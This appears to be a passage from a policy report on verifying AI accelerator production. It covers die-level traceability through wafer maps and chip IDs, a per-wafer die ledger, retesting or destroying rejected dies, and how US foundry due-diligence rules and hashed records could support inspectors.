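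SEMI, a trade association for the chip industry's suppliers, publishes a standard format for these maps called E142. SEMI's *Specification for Substrate Mapping* (2005) covers wafers, the frames that hold a wafer after dicing, and the strips and trays used in assembly. A map can hold bin codes, device identifiers and transfer data, according to PDF Solutions' *Introduction to the SEMI E142 Standard*. Transfer data let a factory trace a die on a tray back to its place on the wafer. A 2020 revision added raw materials and some process conditions to the die records, according to a SEMI summary.

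Sun (2026) warns in *Major Revision Underway for SEMI E142* that the coordinates in wafer-test data depend on the test machine and its settings, and probably differ from the ones E142 uses. If one machine counts columns from the left edge and another from the centre, the same coordinates refer to different dies. SEMI's task force has proposed a standard conversion and planned to put it to a vote in August and September 2026. Until factories adopt a standard conversion, an inspector who merges files from two companies has to first check that both use the same coordinate system.

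Tracking a die also requires an identifier that survives dicing. For digital chips, this is usually an electronic chip ID that the tester writes permanently into the die during wafer test, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Fingerprinting Chips for Traceability*. The ID contains the lot, the wafer number, the die's position on the wafer and the test program used. A 2013 revision of the testing standard IEEE 1149.1 set a general format for such IDs (Electronic Products & Technology, 2017).

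Manufacturers' documents confirm the practice for ordinary chips. Texas Instruments' *Die-ID Registers* describes a 64-bit number that holds the lot, the wafer and the die's coordinates on the wafer. Six bits hold the wafer number, enough to distinguish 25 wafers in a lot. Microchip's *Signature Row* describes a serial number made from the same information, which the chip's processor can read but not erase. Nvidia's driver code in the Linux kernel reads the factory, lot, wafer and coordinates from fuses in its Tegra processors, which are used in cars and robots.

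*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reports that the manufacturer burns a unique secret key into each H100's fuses while making the silicon. Only a security processor inside the chip can read the key, but the chip can use it to prove its identity to an outsider. To connect that identity with a wafer, an inspector would also need the maker's record of which die received which key.

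Packaging plants continue the tracking. In Semiconductor Engineering's article, Gerard John of the packaging company Amkor explains that each substrate arrives with a small square code, which cameras scan at every step. In the last step, the plant marks a barcode on the package and links it to the substrate's code in its database. In a conference talk on testing AI chips, Senthilkumar (2025) says this package barcode links back to the wafer and die IDs. *Die Level Traceability Application Note* (2023), from the packaging company UTAC, lists stock control among the benefits of tracking each die.

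| Stage | Identifier | Link to the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer in the line | Code engraved on the wafer by laser | Heading of the wafer map |
| Wafer test | Position, bin code and electronic chip ID | Wafer map sent to the packaging plant |
| Assembly | Code on the substrate | Record of which dies went onto which substrate |
| Finished package | Barcode or serial number | Sales and shipping records |

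Records for tracking each die exist, but they may be spread across several companies. SEMI's *Specification for Single Device Traceability for the Supply Chain* (2019) covers identifiers from manufacture to the final product, including packages with several dies. Huntley, who works for the software company PDF Solutions, explains that the identifier deliberately excludes production data because hackers and competitors could use it. Each company keeps its own records and releases them under confidentiality agreements. When a package fails, the buyer asks the packaging company for a report that lists the die identifiers, then asks the foundry about those dies. An inspector would have to do the same for a whole year's output and would need a legal right to the answers.

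### The ledger for one wafer

A finished wafer in the running example has 63 die positions. The factory accepts 45 dies and rejects 18. Suppose dicing breaks one of the accepted dies, four go into the die bank, and the plant packages the other 40 as single-die accelerators. Suppose also that 38 of these accelerators pass final test.

| Where the die is now | Dies |
|---|---|
| Rejected at wafer test | 18 |
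| Broken in dicing | 1 |
| In the die bank | 4 |
| In failed packages | 2 |
| In finished accelerators | 38 |
| Total | 63 |

The inspector adds up this column and compares the total with the number of positions on the wafer, without assuming a yield. If only 30 dies pass on the next wafer, the ledger has 33 rejects and still adds up to 63. Accounting for wafers that break during production requires a similar ledger of whole wafers, in which wafers started equal wafers finished plus wafers scrapped plus wafers still in production.

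If the factory could show only 35 accelerators from the first wafer, three dies in the ledger would be unaccounted for, and an inspector could tell which three from their identifiers. Three dies are about five percentage points of yield. Yield in the earlier example often varied by that much from one lot to the next, so an inspector who relied on an average yield would have no reason to suspect that any dies were missing.

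For accelerators with two logic dies, the records also need to list both dies' identifiers under the package's serial number. The dies may come from different wafers, so each wafer's ledger has to keep counting dies rather than packages.

A balanced ledger can still be false. The factory may have processed wafers that it never recorded, or logged good dies as bad. The 18 rejects may have left the scrap store since the factory listed them.

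### Wafers that never enter the ledger

An undeclared wafer leaves no gap in the ledger, because none of its 63 dies was recorded there. A company that declares 100,000 wafers a year and secretly runs another 1,000 gains about 45,000 accepted dies. Chip designers already face a version of this risk. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025) lists overproduction among the threats from the fabrication plant.

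The remedy is for inspectors to count wafers themselves, in person or with cameras they control, as blank wafers enter the line and as finished or scrapped ones leave it. Dieter Rathei of the software company DR Yield told Semiconductor Engineering that a wafer can leave its lot for extra processing or rework, so inspectors would have to read the engraved code on each wafer instead of counting carriers. They would also have to count wafers for other products, or a factory could record AI dies as phone chips.

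Identifiers can also expose hidden wafers after the chips have been sold. If an inspector at a data centre finds an accelerator whose ID is missing from the ledger, someone has made undeclared chips. A company could give an undeclared chip the ID of a declared one, but an inspector who found both would see the duplicate. Semiconductor Engineering notes that attackers can compromise keys stored in fuses, so some designers use a physically unclonable function (PUF) instead. One type reads the pattern of zeros and ones that appears in a small block of memory when it powers up. Random differences between transistors determine the pattern, so nobody can choose it or copy it onto another die.

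PUFs work less well for scrap, because a die must have power before anyone can read its pattern, and a reject with a short circuit may not start. A reject may also lack an electronic ID if it failed before the tester could write one. Its position on the wafer is then the best identifier. After dicing, the dies stay on an adhesive film in a frame while the assembly machine picks up the good ones. The rejects stay in their original places, so an inspector can compare the 18 leftover dies with the 18 failing positions on the map.

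### Retesting a sample of the rejects

The inspector also has to choose some of the 18 rejects at random and have them retested, because counting them does not show that they are defective.

Suppose 1% of the declared rejects are usable. The chance that n random retests find no usable die is then 0.99ⁿ. This falls to 5% at n = 299, so about 300 retests give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The number of retests needed barely depends on the size of the pile, but the number of usable dies grows with it. At 1%, 18,000 rejects from 1,000 wafers would include 180 usable dies, and 1.8 million rejects from 100,000 wafers would include 18,000, enough for about 17,000 single-die accelerators at a packaging yield of 95%. Retesting 300 rejects from each batch is therefore more useful than retesting 300 from a year's production.

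The inspector must choose individual dies from across the whole batch. If every reject on one wafer in 100 is usable and all other rejects are bad, an inspector who retests all 18 rejects on each of 17 random wafers does 306 tests but has only a 16% chance of picking one with usable rejects.

Some rejects work even in an honest factory. In the earlier example of imperfect wafer tests, the factory wrongly rejected 1% of its good dies, so 455 of its roughly 17,000 rejects (2.7%) worked. A sample of 300 rejects would contain eight working dies on average. Finding one therefore proves little unless the factory has already had the chance to clean its probe needles, retest every reject and recover the good ones. Without that step, the inspector has to look for an unusually high rate of working rejects, which takes far more tests. Distinguishing a rate of 3.7% from 2.7% takes about 3,300 tests,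 with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 95% chance of detection.

Retesting is easiest while the wafer is still whole, because the needles, the tester and the test program are already in place. The factory would first submit its bin codes, and the inspector would name the positions to test again. A dishonest factory could write a program that fails chosen dies every time, so an engineer working for the inspectors would have to examine the program or run an independent one. Either way, the chip's designer would have to share details it normally keeps secret.

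Testing loose dies is harder. *Enabling EFA on single DIE*, a paper by Nvidia engineers on electrical failure analysis, describes special fixtures for probing one die at a time. The engineers' alternative was to package the die first, but adding an interposer and HBM had increased packaging time from about three days to more than three weeks. Commercial equipment for testing loose dies now exists, including an Advantest machine mentioned in Semiconductor Engineering's *Singulated Die Test Ensures Stacked Die Quality As Power Density Rises*. The article adds that such testing lets a factory hold back bad dies for study while the good ones go on to packaging.

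A chip's own security can also stop the inspector from retesting a die. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*, which covers an open-source security block for chips, describes a series of life-cycle states. Engineers can reach the test circuits in the initial test states, but the chip closes that access once testing ends, and a die in the "Scrap" state allows none. If a chip works this way, the inspector has to retest the die before the factory marks it as scrap.

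The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) requires independent laboratory tests for chip exports to China. This requirement is a precedent for outside testing, but it covers finished products, which can be tested without probe needles or special fixtures.

Some faults are intermittent. A die may fail when hot and pass when cool, or fail one time in three because of a weak connection. A change caused by such a fault is not evidence of fraud, so the inspector should repeat the test under the original conditions. Intermittent faults also require a larger sample. If a usable die passes only half of its retests, the inspector needs about 600 retests for the same 95% chance.

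A factory can also change which dies it accepts. If it added the grade from the harvesting example, for dies that had lost one cluster of blocks, one or two of the 18 rejects on an average wafer would become products without any change to the silicon. The ledger therefore needs to record the test program version for each result and every change of a die from rejected to accepted. An agreement also needs its own definition of "usable", because a die too slow or damaged for any current product could still run AI models, and a retest against the maker's sales criteria would miss it.

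A chip's status can change after sale. When some GPUs of the H100's generation come in for diagnosis, Nvidia blows fuses to switch off faulty memory channels so customers can keep using them. This also changes the measurements that the chips report, and Nvidia warned that some would therefore fail their identity checks. A registry of finished accelerators would need to record such repairs, or its inspectors would suspect tampering.

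### Destroying the rejects

Destroying the rejected dies avoids most of these testing problems. If the inspector counts the 18 rejects, matches them with their positions on the map and watches a machine crush them, it no longer matters whether the tester was right, because a factory that labelled a good die as bad has lost that die. The inspector needs the match with the map to make sure that the pieces going into the machine are the listed dies and not blank silicon or scrap from another product.

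An 814 mm² die at the full thickness of a standard wafer weighs about 1.5 grams, so the 1.8 million rejects from 100,000 wafers weigh under three tonnes. That is little enough that inspectors could seal a month's rejects in a locked store and destroy them in one visit.

The burden on the factory is greater. It would lose the dies it rejected by mistake, up to 455 per 1,000 wafers in the example, unless it retested them first. It would also lose dies that a future grade might have saved, and failed dies that its engineers study to raise the yield. An agreement could let the engineers keep a limited number of failed dies, listed by position and subject to surprise checks.

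Failed packages need the same treatment. Only two of the 63 dies in the ledger are in failed packages, but most of the logic dies in such packages may be good, as the packaging example showed. Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, defective chips count as functional until they are certified destroyed. If that rule also covered dies, the wafer in the example would count as 63 chips at first, and the factory would have a strong reason to invite the inspectors to crush the 18 rejects.

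### Where to count

Tracking every die takes work at every stage, so an agreement might require counts at only one or two stages. In a conference talk, Hurtarte (2025) lists the points at which manufacturers test an AI accelerator: on the wafer, as a loose die, as a module after the dies are attached, at final test, and in a full system. Machines handle units one at a time at each point, so each is a practical place to count.

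Suppose a company finishes 1,000 wafers and accepts 45,000 dies. It secretly removes 5,000, packages the other 40,000, and 38,000 pass final test.

| What the inspector counts | Count | Yields needed to predict accelerators | What the count misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished wafers | 1,000 | Die yield and packaging yield | Anything removed after the line |
| Accepted dies | 45,000 | Packaging yield | Good dies labelled as rejects, and anything removed later |
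| Dies entering assembly | 40,000 | Packaging yield | The 5,000 dies, and anything removed later |
| Accelerators that pass | 38,000 | None | The 5,000 dies and any working parts in failed packages |

A count at final test is exact and doesn't depend on a yield estimate. It is enough if the agreement limits only declared production, but it would miss all 5,000 stolen dies. An inspector who also counts finished wafers can see that output is low, but a die yield of 63% instead of 71% would explain the shortfall equally well. The inspector can tell theft from low yield by counting dies before and after the point where they were stolen. If 45,000 dies leave wafer test, 40,000 enter assembly and the die bank is empty, 5,000 are missing.

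A blind spot before packaging matters more if someone could turn stolen dies into finished chips elsewhere. They would need HBM and a packaging plant outside the inspectors' view, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative to TSMC's CoWoS at comparable scale or yield. But a smaller or less efficient plant may be enough. Huawei used the dies it obtained from TSMC in its own accelerators, even though Epoch AI assumes that a fifth of its packages fail. Counting packages at TSMC's plants would have missed those dies.

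### A partial example in US export law

After the Huawei case, the United States gave packaging companies a role in checking what foundries ship. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule described earlier, which lawyers call the foundry due-diligence rule. It requires a company with the right status to vouch for an advanced logic chip. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from the US think tank CSIS, explains that foundries had previously struggled to detect customers who misstated a chip's performance.

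That company can be the designer. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, explains that a government committee approves designers after considering factors such as their compliance record and links with other companies. Designers not yet approved can qualify as "authorised" if they meet certain conditions, but ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* notes that this brings extra checks and quarterly reports. For other designers' chips, an approved packaging company can attest to the transistor count instead, without having to understand the design. This helps because, as Huntley points out, packaging companies may not know what a die does, and designers may not want them to know.

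The attestation covers the type of chip but does not account for every die. If a foundry ships 45,000 dies and the packaging company truthfully vouches for the 40,000 it packages, the other 5,000 remain unexplained. To find them, the government would need to know how many dies the foundry shipped and how many the packaging company received, packaged, scrapped and stored. Both companies probably have these figures already, since the assembly machines work from wafer maps.

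Enforcement is also uncertain. CSIS doubts that the Bureau of Industry and Security has the capacity to track so many transactions. In May 2025, the agency announced that it was rescinding a related rule on exports of AI chips, but according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026), it had still not formally done so. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China wrote to the agency that the announcement had also created doubt about the foundry rule, making it unclear whether a company like TSMC could again ship unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without the checks. The foundry rule has not lapsed, though, and in April 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) extended the deadline for designers to apply for approval to 31 December.

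### Who could be trusted with the records

Koopmanschap and Barten consider it technically sufficient to track each chip from fabrication to installation, control transfers, and halt production at any fab that inspectors cannot track. They leave aside legal and commercial obstacles, which are considerable. A complete set of wafer maps would reveal a factory's yield, recurring faults and customers' order volumes.

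*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem most directly. It examines attacks on chips from design through manufacturing and concludes that no single countermeasure gives enough protection. It recommends several layers of checks, with the strictest for the most critical chips, and suggests neutral third-party verifiers and ways of sharing data that protect trade secrets. The paper is mainly about whether a chip's hardware can be trusted, so it supports the general approach of a die ledger more than any particular count. Layered checks do suit the ledger's three weaknesses, because counting wafers won't catch false test results and retesting rejects won't reveal hidden wafers.

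Inspectors could also keep the work manageable by checking the most important wafers more closely. Epoch AI estimates that AI accelerators took up about a tenth of advanced wafers in 2025. Inspectors could keep a full ledger for those wafers and only count the rest, occasionally checking that a wafer declared as phone chips does carry phone chips.

Inspectors could check the data while still protecting it. A factory could keep its wafer maps and, on the day of each test, send the verifier only a hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. The verifier would later request a random selection of maps, recalculate their hashes and compare them with the ones it received. This would help because wafer maps are easy to edit. A manual from the factory software company Critical Manufacturing explains how to change bin codes and update the recorded quantities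 to match. A hash would expose changes made after the test, but it cannot reveal a result that was false from the start, so inspectors would still have to retest or destroy the rejects.
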